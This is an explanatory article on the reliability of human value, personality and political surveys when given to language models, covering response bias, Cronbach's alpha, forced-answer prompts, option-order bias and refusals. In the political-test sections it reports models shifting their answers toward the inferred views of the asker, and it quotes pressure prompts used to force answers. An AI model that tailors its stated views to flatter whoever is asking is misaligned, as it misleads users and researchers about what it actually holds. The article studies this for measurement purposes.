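# Whether Human Preference and Value Surveys Give Reliable Answers When Put to Language Models

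## Survey terms and how a questionnaire is given to a language model

Psychologists and pollsters measure people's values, preferences and personality traits by asking them fixed questions and scoring the answers by a fixed rule. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have reported the scores as facts about the models, for example that one leans left politically or that another avoids risk. Safety researchers use these scores to look for harmful tendencies, and social scientists use them to judge whether a model could stand in for human respondents. Both groups assume that a model's answers depend on what the questions ask.

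In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that the models often agreed both with statements like "I am extraverted" and with opposites like "I am introverted". Either answer alone would suggest a trait, but together they don't show which trait the model has, since a tendency to agree with any statement would produce both. Averaging the answers doesn't solve the problem. If a model answers 4 to both statements on a scale from 1 to 5, the usual scoring reverses the second answer to 2, and the average of 3 makes the model look balanced between extraversion and introversion.

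### Instruments, items and scores

An *instrument* is a questionnaire or set of choice tasks with a fixed scoring rule, built to measure one or more traits, values or preferences. Each question, statement or choice in it is an *item*. Many instruments collect answers on a *Likert scale*, an ordered set such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An item is *reverse-keyed* if agreeing with it lowers the score for the trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives an example from neuroticism, where agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. On a 1-to-5 scale, the scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6 before adding up the answers, so that a high number always means more of the trait.

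Mixing the two keyings lets the scorer see a *response bias*, a tendency to favour one end of the scale, one label or one position whatever the item says. The best-known response bias is *acquiescence*, agreeing with statements regardless of content. For their 2023 experiment Sühr and colleagues defined an "agree bias" as the average recoded score on the ordinary items minus the average recoded score on the reverse-keyed ones:

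$$a = \bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reverse-keyed}}$$

A respondent who answers based on the content of the items should score near 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. Roughly a million people who filled in the questionnaire online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, clearly outside the human range.

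*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result across items, wordings and occasions. *Validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. An instrument can't be valid unless it is reliable, but it can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011, *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*). Researchers check validity by testing whether scores relate to other scores as theory predicts (convergent validity) and whether they match behaviour in realistic settings (ecological validity).

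The instruments that researchers have borrowed most often, or that matter most for what follows, are these:

- **IPIP Big Five Markers**: 50 statements on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the "Big Five" personality traits.
- **IPIP-NEO-300**: 300 statements on the same traits, 60 for each.
- **BFI-2**: a 60-item Big Five questionnaire that splits each trait into three narrower ones.
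- **Risk-preference battery of Frey and colleagues**: self-report scales and lottery-style tasks on willingness to take risks.
- **Political Compass Test**: 62 propositions that place a respondent on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one.
- **Moral Foundations Questionnaire**: how strongly a respondent endorses care, fairness, ingroup, authority and purity.
- **Ambivalent Sexism Inventory**: hostile sexism, and the "benevolent" kind that treats women as pure but dependent on men.
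- **Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale**: prejudice against Black people that rests on the belief that they violate traditional American values.
- **World Values Survey**: questions on values and attitudes put to people in many countries.
- **American Community Survey**: a yearly US survey on matters such as income, health and housing, which reaches more than 3 million people according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Large language models and surveys*.

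### Cronbach's alpha

The usual figure for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, named after the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who published it in 1951 (Louis Guttman had derived it earlier). Alpha is high, as Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024) explain in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, when the scores on different items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. *Thinking thrice about sum scores* gives the formula:

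$$\alpha = \frac{p}{p-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_Y^2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the number of items, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $j$ across respondents, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. Alpha is 0 when the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the totals then equals the sum of the item variances. As the items become more positively correlated, the variance of the totals grows well beyond that sum and alpha rises towards 1.

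Take four respondents and three items:

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The item variances are 1.25, 1 and 2, which sum to 4.25. The variance of the totals is 11.25. So alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 4.25/11.25), or about 0.93, which is excellent by most textbook standards.

But the calculation doesn't take the wording of the items into account. The four respondents may differ in how much they worry, or only in how high a number they like to pick. To tell these apart, suppose that item 3 had been reverse-keyed and that the respondents had picked the same numbers anyway. Recoding turns their answers to it into 5, 3, 3 and 1, the totals become 9, 8, 11 and 10, the variance of the totals falls to 1.25, and alpha falls to −3.6. Respondents who went by content would have answered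 item 3 the other way round, and recoding would have restored the alpha of 0.93. A high alpha shows that answers move together, but either a trait or a response bias can cause this, and Meyer and colleagues found that response bias did so in language models.

Length inflates alpha too. For items with equal variances, alpha depends only on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

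$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

With an average correlation of just 0.1 between items, alpha is 0.53 for ten items and 0.87 for sixty. Tavakol and Dennick give the commonly accepted range as 0.70 to 0.95, so adding questions can bring a weakly correlated set of items into that range. They also stress that alpha is a property of the scores from one particular sample, so a figure that a publisher obtained from one group of people doesn't apply to anyone else, let alone to a model.

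The 2023 experiments by Sühr and colleagues show that a high alpha can mean little. They had each model fill in the BFI-2 a hundred times under different personas, which were short invented self-descriptions placed in the prompt. With earlier answers left visible, alpha averaged 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, against 0.87 in a human sample. They then used factor analysis to test whether the answers grouped together as the questionnaire's design predicts. On a fit index where 0.95 counts as acceptable, the structure that divides each trait into three narrower ones scored 0.90 for people, 0.61 for Llama 2 and 0.55 for GPT-4. Alpha presupposes that the items measure one thing, so it can't be interpreted as reliability when the structure fits this badly.

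### Three designs called "forced choice"

The literature uses one name for three designs that act on different parts of an answer.

A *forced answer* is an instruction that the model must pick one listed option and may not refuse or comment. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "forced choice" for such instructions, for example "You have to pick one of the four options" at the end of a prompt. The instruction converts refusals and hedges into scorable answers, so the scores don't show which answers the model would have given without it.

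A *no-neutral scale* has no middle or "no preference" option. The Political Compass Test uses one, with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An indifferent respondent has to pick a side, and a small bias can decide which. Models' answers depend a good deal on whether a middle option is offered. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report in *QSTN*, a paper on a software package for running such surveys, that 67% of the models they tested chose the middle significantly more often when a 5-point scale supplied one, and 89% did so with an 11-point scale.

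Forcing an answer and removing the neutral option are independent design choices. A model forced to answer on a 5-point scale can still choose "neither agree nor disagree", and a model given a scale with no neutral option can still write a paragraph on both sides of the question unless it is also forced to pick an answer.

In a *paired choice*, the respondent compares two statements or outcomes and indicates which fits better or which it prefers. Psychologists usually call this "forced choice". There is no "agree" option, so acquiescence can't bias the answers, but a habit of picking the left-hand or first-listed option still can. Some paired choices don't force the respondent to choose. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses 30 pairs of statements with a 7-point answer scale, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", and the midpoint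 favors neither statement. If every point for one trait is a point lost to another, the scores rank traits within one respondent but can't show whether one respondent has more of a trait than another.

The term "forced choice" doesn't specify whether a model could decline to answer or give a neutral response when its preferences were measured, or whether it rated items or compared them.

### Rewritten items that catch a respondent who isn't reading

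An *adversarial item version* is an item rewritten to expose respondents that ignore its content. There are two kinds, which require opposite things of the respondent.

Some versions of a survey item change its meaning, so an answer based on content must change too. Reversal replaces a statement with its opposite, and negation inserts a "not". In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) used edits like these, which change the wording slightly but the meaning a lot. They found notable gaps between models' answers and people's, even for Centaur, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. A single reversed pair is weak evidence, because few opposites are exact and a person can sincerely agree a little with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The evidence comes from averages over many pairs, where people's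 bias toward agreeing is near zero.

Other versions keep the meaning of the question, so the answer should stay the same. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varied the instruction template, the phrasing of items, the language, and the labels and order of the options. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, even changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". Because paraphrasing can slightly change the meaning for anybody, they gave both wordings to 150 people and judged the models against human consistency. For reversed options and punctuation changes, they expected nearly every answer to stay the same.

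Passing one sort of test is only weak evidence of passing the other. The table covers four simple respondents. "Answer" here means the wording of the chosen option, and when the options are reversed, 5 stands for "strongly disagree".

| How the respondent picks | Paraphrase: should stay | Options reversed: should stay | Item reversed: should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By content | stays | stays | changes |
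| Always "agree" | stays | stays | **stays** |
| Always the number 5 | stays | **changes** | **stays** |
| At random | **varies** | **varies** | varies, right only by luck |

A respondent who always agrees is especially dangerous because its answers look flawless until someone reverses an item. This extreme does occur in practice. Meyer and colleagues found that 5 of their 56 models returned the same number for all 300 items of a personality questionnaire. Such a model would very likely pass any paraphrase test. *Counterbalancing*, which means asking every item with its answer options in each order or labelling, shows whether a model favours certain positions or labels and lets the researcher average out those habits, but it does nothing about a habit of agreeing.

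### Putting the questions to a model

Someone who surveys a model has to make several decisions that a paper questionnaire never raises, and each can move the scores.

The first step is to write the prompt, which Röttger and colleagues build from up to four parts: an opening question that asks for the model's opinion, the proposition, the list of options, and sometimes a line that forces an answer. An example included only to show the answer format can change the results. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 a dummy question ending in "Answer: C". By one common way of reading answers, the model then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction.

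The researcher also chooses the context, meaning the text that the model can see when it answers. They can put each item in a fresh conversation, ask the items one after another in a single conversation, or present the whole questionnaire and collect all the answers at once. Classical test theory treats items as repeated measurements. This is implausible for people because, as *Scale validation in applied health research* points out, nobody can return a person to their earlier state after each answer. A researcher can do this with a model by starting a new conversation for each item, but this takes more computing time. For a 16-question survey, Kreutner and colleagues needed 16 calls with fresh contexts but only one with the whole questionnaire on a single page.

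The researcher also has to decide what counts as the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one method ignores the written reply and counts the option label most likely to be the first token as the answer. In the 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, that label differed from the written reply in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. This is partly because chat models open with "Sure" or with a refusal, and the label probabilities at that point are only weakly related to what follows.

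*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on newer models. The models had to predict how particular people would vote or answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's own "values", but the differences in stability between methods are large. The study measured how well answers agreed when the order and labelling of the options changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, restricting the output to the valid options scored 0.74, and letting the model write freely and then classifying the text scored 0.76. Every method did badly with the smallest models. A model restricted to the valid options can't refuse, so the software forces an answer even if the prompt doesn't demand one.

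*Temperature* sets how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so a researcher learns almost nothing about reliability by repeating a question. Meyer and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues both used a temperature of zero. Jung and colleagues kept each model's default temperature and ran everything five times. Raising the temperature doesn't guarantee varied answers. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas gave the same answer to most BFI-2 items even at temperature 1.

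Researchers also need a rule for recording refusals. Wang and colleagues counted them as a separate category and found that the smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the opinion questions. Sühr and colleagues recorded each non-response as a 3, the middle of the scale. This is convenient, but it makes refusals indistinguishable from neutral answers. A model that refused every item would average exactly 3 on every trait and have an agree bias of exactly 0, the same scores as an ideally attentive and perfectly neutral person.

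### What a survey assumes about its respondent

Human questionnaires assume that a single person is answering, though their instructions rarely say so. With a language model, it is unclear whether to treat the system as one individual whose answers vary a little, or as a population from which each prompt draws a different member. This matters for alpha and factor analysis, which need many respondents who differ from each other. A researcher who treats a model as an individual has to compare across models, while one who treats it as a population has to create the members with personas, without knowing how far the result depends on those personas. Jung and colleagues left both statistics out because nobody has established what a proper sample of language models would be.

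Surveys also assume that respondents understand the items and that the items apply to them. Current models easily parse the sentence "I like to go to parties", but they have no body and can't attend one. Census questions about income or housing fit models even less well, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' answers to them were closer to an even spread over the options than to the answers of any human group.

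Pollsters also rely on most people having some reason to answer truthfully, and they worry about *socially desirable responding*, in which people choose the answer that makes the best impression. Promising anonymity helps with people, but it is hard to see what it would do for a model, whose training rewarded answers that human raters liked. Sühr and colleagues suggest that this training may have caused the agree bias of the 2023 models, since raters tend to prefer a model that agrees with them.

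The remaining assumption is that respondents remember their earlier answers, and with a model the researcher decides whether this holds. People remember what they have already said and try not to contradict it. If each question is asked in a fresh context, the model has no earlier answers to refer to, so any agreement between its answers must come from the model itself or from the shared format of the prompts. When the questions share a context, the model can see its earlier answers, and it may be keeping to a principle or merely continuing a pattern.

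Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the whole practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would pronounce the robot dead if the number were 0. Their argument doesn't require that models lack personality, which they think nobody can prove. It rests on a property that statisticians can test, *measurement invariance*. Write the answer to item $i$ as

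$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item picks it up, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha) and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. An instrument is invariant between two groups if respondents with the same $\xi$ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Without that, a 4 from a person and a 4 from a model are not the same measurement. The standard test compares the values of $\lambda_i$ and $\alpha_i$ between the groups, and it presupposes that the trait structure fits each group on its own. In the 2023 experiments it fitted none of the three models, so the comparison with people could not even begin.

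## The Political Compass Test with and without a forced answer

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test. Four gave no usable answers, so they couldn't be scored. The researchers then pressed the models to answer, and the results are still the clearest demonstration of how forcing an answer affects a score.

The test's 62 propositions are single sentences, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". Eighteen concern personal social values, 14 the economy, 12 wider society, 7 one's country and the world, 6 sex and 5 religion. There is no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates between −10 and +10, where negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. The official weights are secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating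 the digital spectrum*, recovered them almost exactly by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis and one towards neither.

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options, and the other two let the model write freely and classified the text. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5. Only three checked robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. One paper defended forcing an answer by saying that it gave the model the freedom to show its inherent biases. Another asked up to ten times and filled in a random answer if the model still hadn't chosen an option.

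### Four experiments on the same propositions

The first experiment showed each model the proposition and the four options without telling it to choose. An answer was valid if it named exactly one option. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave valid answers most often, at 76% and 71%. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave valid answers 45% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version 6.5%. One version of GPT-3.5 gave a single valid answer. The other version, both versions of GPT-4, and Zephyr (a model built on Mistral 7B) gave none.

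Few of the invalid answers were outright refusals. Two of the researchers read a sample of 100, and in 95 the model said it couldn't express an opinion, typically with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But 63 argued both sides of the proposition, 22 argued for one side, and 6 refused to answer. Neutrality and ambivalence are reasonable responses to a political proposition, but this test can't record them.

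The second experiment added instructions of increasing force. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", the next told the model that it had to pick an option, and the last two added "or I will lose my job" and then "and my grandmother will die". GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers at any level, while at least 81% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but largely stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. One version of Mistral 7B gave a valid answer every time. The wording of the instruction therefore partly determined which models received a political score.

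In the third experiment, the researchers kept the "lose my job" prompt and reworded only the opening question, in ten ways that mean nearly the same thing. They used the two models that had complied best, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on the propositions and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both gaps are wider than the one the test's website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Still, both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under every wording.

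In the last experiment, the same two models were given no answer options and were asked to write a blog post, speak on a podcast, answer a reporter and so on. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched those of human readers in 99% to 100% of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it had options but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. On the economic propositions, about two thirds of the changes were from left to right, and on the social ones most were from authoritarian to libertarian.

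Response bias would also produce a one-way change like this, so the free text is not necessarily the true opinion. The models may agree too readily when they see a list of options, or disagree too readily when they write opinion pieces. In the sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 79% of the free texts disagreed with the proposition. The researchers also told the models to take a "clear stance" in the free text, so both formats forced an answer. Even in free text, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across prompts on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

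### Whether a forced answer reveals a view

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, a researcher who forces it to take one can't draw conclusions about the model from the side it takes. The test is supposed to measure the model, but the prompt made it take a side. Similarly, a person who has never thought about inflation targets will tick a box if a pollster insists on an answer, but the pollster learns little about the person from it.

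The argument is strongest for the propositions on which the forced answer changed with the wording. If GPT-3.5 had a settled view on sex outside marriage that it didn't state unless forced, it should have given the same answer each time. The argument is weaker where the answer stayed the same under every wording, because a settled view could explain that consistency, though so could a tendency to agree.

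Neutrality may be a trained habit that hides a real leaning. Of the 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion and 22 included an argument for one side only, so at least 17 included both.

Newer evidence supports the first half of this reply. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. In most of them, the user revealed a political identity, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 92% and Google's Gemma 4 in all of them. All six systems took sides on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows that they can state a preference and that their restraint on abortion is a policy.

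The second half doesn't follow. On pizza, every system moved towards the user's stated preference, and three of the six mostly deflected the question when the user had stated none. The systems rarely answered on abortion, and their answers followed different patterns. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Mistral's system averaged between 6.7 and 8.4 for every type of user, which looks like a leaning. DeepSeek's averaged 0.1 for strong conservatives and as much as 8.2 for other users. If DeepSeek's usual restraint hides anything, it is mainly a tendency to agree with the user. These averages are only suggestive, because they come from the minority of questions that the systems answered.

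If a model has a concealed political leaning, its forced answers should stay on the same side when the researcher changes the wording, the order of the options or the apparent identity of the asker, and it should lean the same way in tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. If it has no views, its answers should change with the format or the asker.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, scored near the centre on three political tests, while chat models scored left of it. This suggests that the later training that taught models to decline political questions may also have created the leaning, rather than hiding an earlier one. But base models often answer incoherently, and incoherent answers also average out near the centre.

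### The same test on newer models

GPT-4 resisted forced answers in early 2024, but newer open models usually comply in English. When *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) told them to give only one choice, between 0.3% and 1.8% of their English answers were unusable, though one Llama 3.1 model reached 29% in Russian. Researchers still use the fixed options, partly because free text takes more computation. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million answers using 200,000 personas, and they say free text would have been computationally impractical at that scale.

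The direction of the scores has been fairly consistent across studies. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) averaged GPT-4.1's answer probabilities over two orders of the options and got (−8.38, −8.10), deep in the libertarian-left corner. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, instructions, labels and order. They read the probabilities of the four labels directly, so the models could not decline to answer. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

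Debevc and colleagues also measured the share of individual answers that pointed in the libertarian-left direction, which would be 50% by chance. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both axes, so its position near the centre reflected random answers, not moderate views. The largest scored about 70%, which is a real tendency, though roughly three in ten answers still pointed the other way. The order of the options also affects the result a great deal unless researchers average over different orders. A respondent that always picks the first option, whatever the question, lands more than 4 points from the centre on the social axis.

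A habit of agreeing can't explain the leftward scores. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the propositions by hand and found 36 where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one. A model that agreed with everything would score to the right.

But the direction of the lean changed when the prompt identified the asker as conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel required one-letter answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left by default. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", five of the six moved to the right of centre. GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2. On a separate set of opinion-poll questions, introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat moved the answers only about an eighth as far as introducing the asker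 as a conservative Republican. When the models were asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, with no identity given, they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Some of the shift may be instruction-following, since "as a conservative Republican" can read like a request for a conservative answer. Either way, a forced answer under the default prompt partly reflects the model's guess about who is asking.

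The wording of the prompt also matters. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that phrasing could significantly change the scores, while settings such as temperature hardly did. Further training also changed the scores, but political text had no different effect from neutral text. Barmettler (2026) reports in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* that Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) found that which model was answering explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing under 2%. These findings are compatible because rewording a question can shift a model's coordinates without changing which of two very different models is further left. Larger models' answers also tend to change less when questions are paraphrased.

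Evidence from tasks that don't ask models for an opinion suggests a modest political leaning. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models raised in open-ended text, how early they raised them and how far they developed them. All eight fell in the libertarian-left quadrant on all three measures. Because the models weren't forced to choose an answer, this is better evidence of a real leaning than repeating the questionnaire would be.

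Barmettler's own experiment shows how a forced answer can make a habit of voting no look like a political position. Sixty-six models leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire, but when eight leading models had to vote yes or no on 48 real Swiss referendums, most agreed best with centrist parties. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three, rejecting 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. A model that rejects nearly every proposal will agree with whichever parties oppose change, whatever those parties' reasons.

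### Refusals counted as moral judgments

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one other person. Pulling the lever is the utilitarian answer, because fewer people die. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, was far more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which doesn't. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

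Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and three other models. The original prompt names the trolley problem without describing it, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requires a yes or no. Himmelreich also changed one thing at a time, reversing the order of "Yes or No", describing the dilemma in full, or asking "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" instead. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

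| Model | Original | Order reversed | Dilemma described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of cases and no in only 17%. It refused in 21% and wrote something without a clear answer in 48%, so the low share of yes answers doesn't show a firm moral objection. Excluding refusals and unclear answers raises that share to 45%, still far below 99%. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice triggered safety behaviour, which the earlier study had read as a moral stance.

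GPT-4o said yes every time to the version with the full description, which still asks "Should I", so the difference between "should" and "permissible" doesn't by itself explain why its answers changed between versions. The two questions do differ, because a person can think that pulling the lever is allowed without thinking that anyone ought to do it. GPT-4o-mini's perfect scores are less trustworthy, since it kept saying yes even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

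The results were different for the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. GPT-4o never said yes under any wording and almost always gave a clear no, so its refusals did not hide a yes. The reasoning model o3-mini refused 86% of the time and said yes 2% of the time under the original prompt, but said yes 71% of the time when the prompt described the dilemma. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether refusals hide an answer.

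Even a model's refusal rate isn't fixed. The same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which are outside the model. In Barmettler's referendum experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the votes in German when given only a short summary, and 13% when given the full official booklet.

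Researchers still convert refusals into answers in several ways. Barmettler replaced unreadable questionnaire answers with the midpoint of the scale, though the main result held with other values. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) resubmitted refused prompts up to five more times, which favours whatever a model writes when it doesn't refuse. Timoneda points out that if refusals are scored at the midpoint, a model that refuses everyone can get the same average on abortion as one that tells liberals and conservatives what they each want to hear.

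The alternative is to report refusals as a separate result, as Timoneda does. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) did the same for 146,350 texts that six companies' models wrote about issues in the Swedish election, and found that only 0.9% were refusals. Models that decline to give an opinion on an issue may still readily write about it when a user asks for writing help, and researchers can see which side those texts take without forcing an answer.

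## Census and World Values Survey questions with the answer options rearranged

A model that answers every question may still choose by the letter in front of an option or by the option's place in the list. Suppose it picks A when the options are "A. Yes" and "B. No", and picks A again when they are "A. No" and "B. Yes". The two answers contradict each other, but a researcher who used only the first order would have recorded a yes.

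This simple swap leaves A at the top both times, so it can't show whether the model favors the letter A (label bias) or the first position (position bias). To separate the two, researchers have to shuffle letters and positions independently, so that some prompts list "B. Yes" above "A. No". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues did this with exam questions in 2024 and found that labels mattered more than positions. On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were evenly distributed over four letters, Llama 30B chose A 35% of the time and D only 16%. GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32%, so no single correction would suit every model.

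### Twenty-five census questions and 43 models

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The questions covered topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. For each question, the researchers took the probability a model gave each option letter as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. They could then compare each model's distribution over the answers with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

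They then repeated each question with the answers in different orders, keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and measured what they called A-bias. For a question with $k$ options it is

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{"A"})$ is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. A model that chooses by content scores 0, because each answer is labelled A equally often. A model that always picks A scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and the bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Training models to follow instructions didn't reduce it much.

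The researchers suspected that models favour the letter A because so many English sentences begin with the word "A". They tested this on a set of older open models by relabelling option B as "I", which begins even more sentences, and the small models switched to favouring "I". Replacing the usual letters with R, S, N and so on weakened the label bias somewhat, but the models' answers then depended more on the order of the options.

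Averaging over the orders removes both biases from the score, and very little preference for any answer remained. The paper's example is the question of whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months, to which most Americans answer no. With "A. Yes" listed first, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "A. No" listed first, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. After rescaling, the probability of "yes" is 88% in one order and 16% in the other, which averages to 52%.

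To measure how evenly answers are spread, the researchers used normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i}{\log k}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. $H$ is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when every answer is equally likely. In the census data, $H$ varies widely from question to question. The base models' averaged answers had an entropy of about 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. Instruction-tuned models varied more but mostly came no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

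The pattern also held on opinion polls and the World Values Survey, so it isn't limited to census questions, which fit models badly. A more serious limitation is that the study relied on the probabilities models assign to the answer letters, which often disagree with what a chat model goes on to write.

### Why random answers seem to represent somebody

Researchers often compare a model's distribution of answers with those of different social groups and report the closest group as the one whose opinions the model represents. This goes wrong if the model answers at random. Take a yes-or-no question on which the model's answers split 50–50, and a group in which a share $p$ says yes. The study's measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then

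$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

| Group | Yes | No | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55% | 45% | 0.01 |
| Q | 70% | 30% | 0.09 |
| R | 90% | 10% | 0.51 |
| S | 10% | 90% | 0.51 |

The model seems to represent group P, although its answers are coin flips and reflect no opinion. Groups R and S hold opposite views but get the same score, because the distance depends only on how divided a group is. The model's answers also match those of P's members no more often than those of anyone else, because a coin flip matches the answer of a member of any of these groups half the time.

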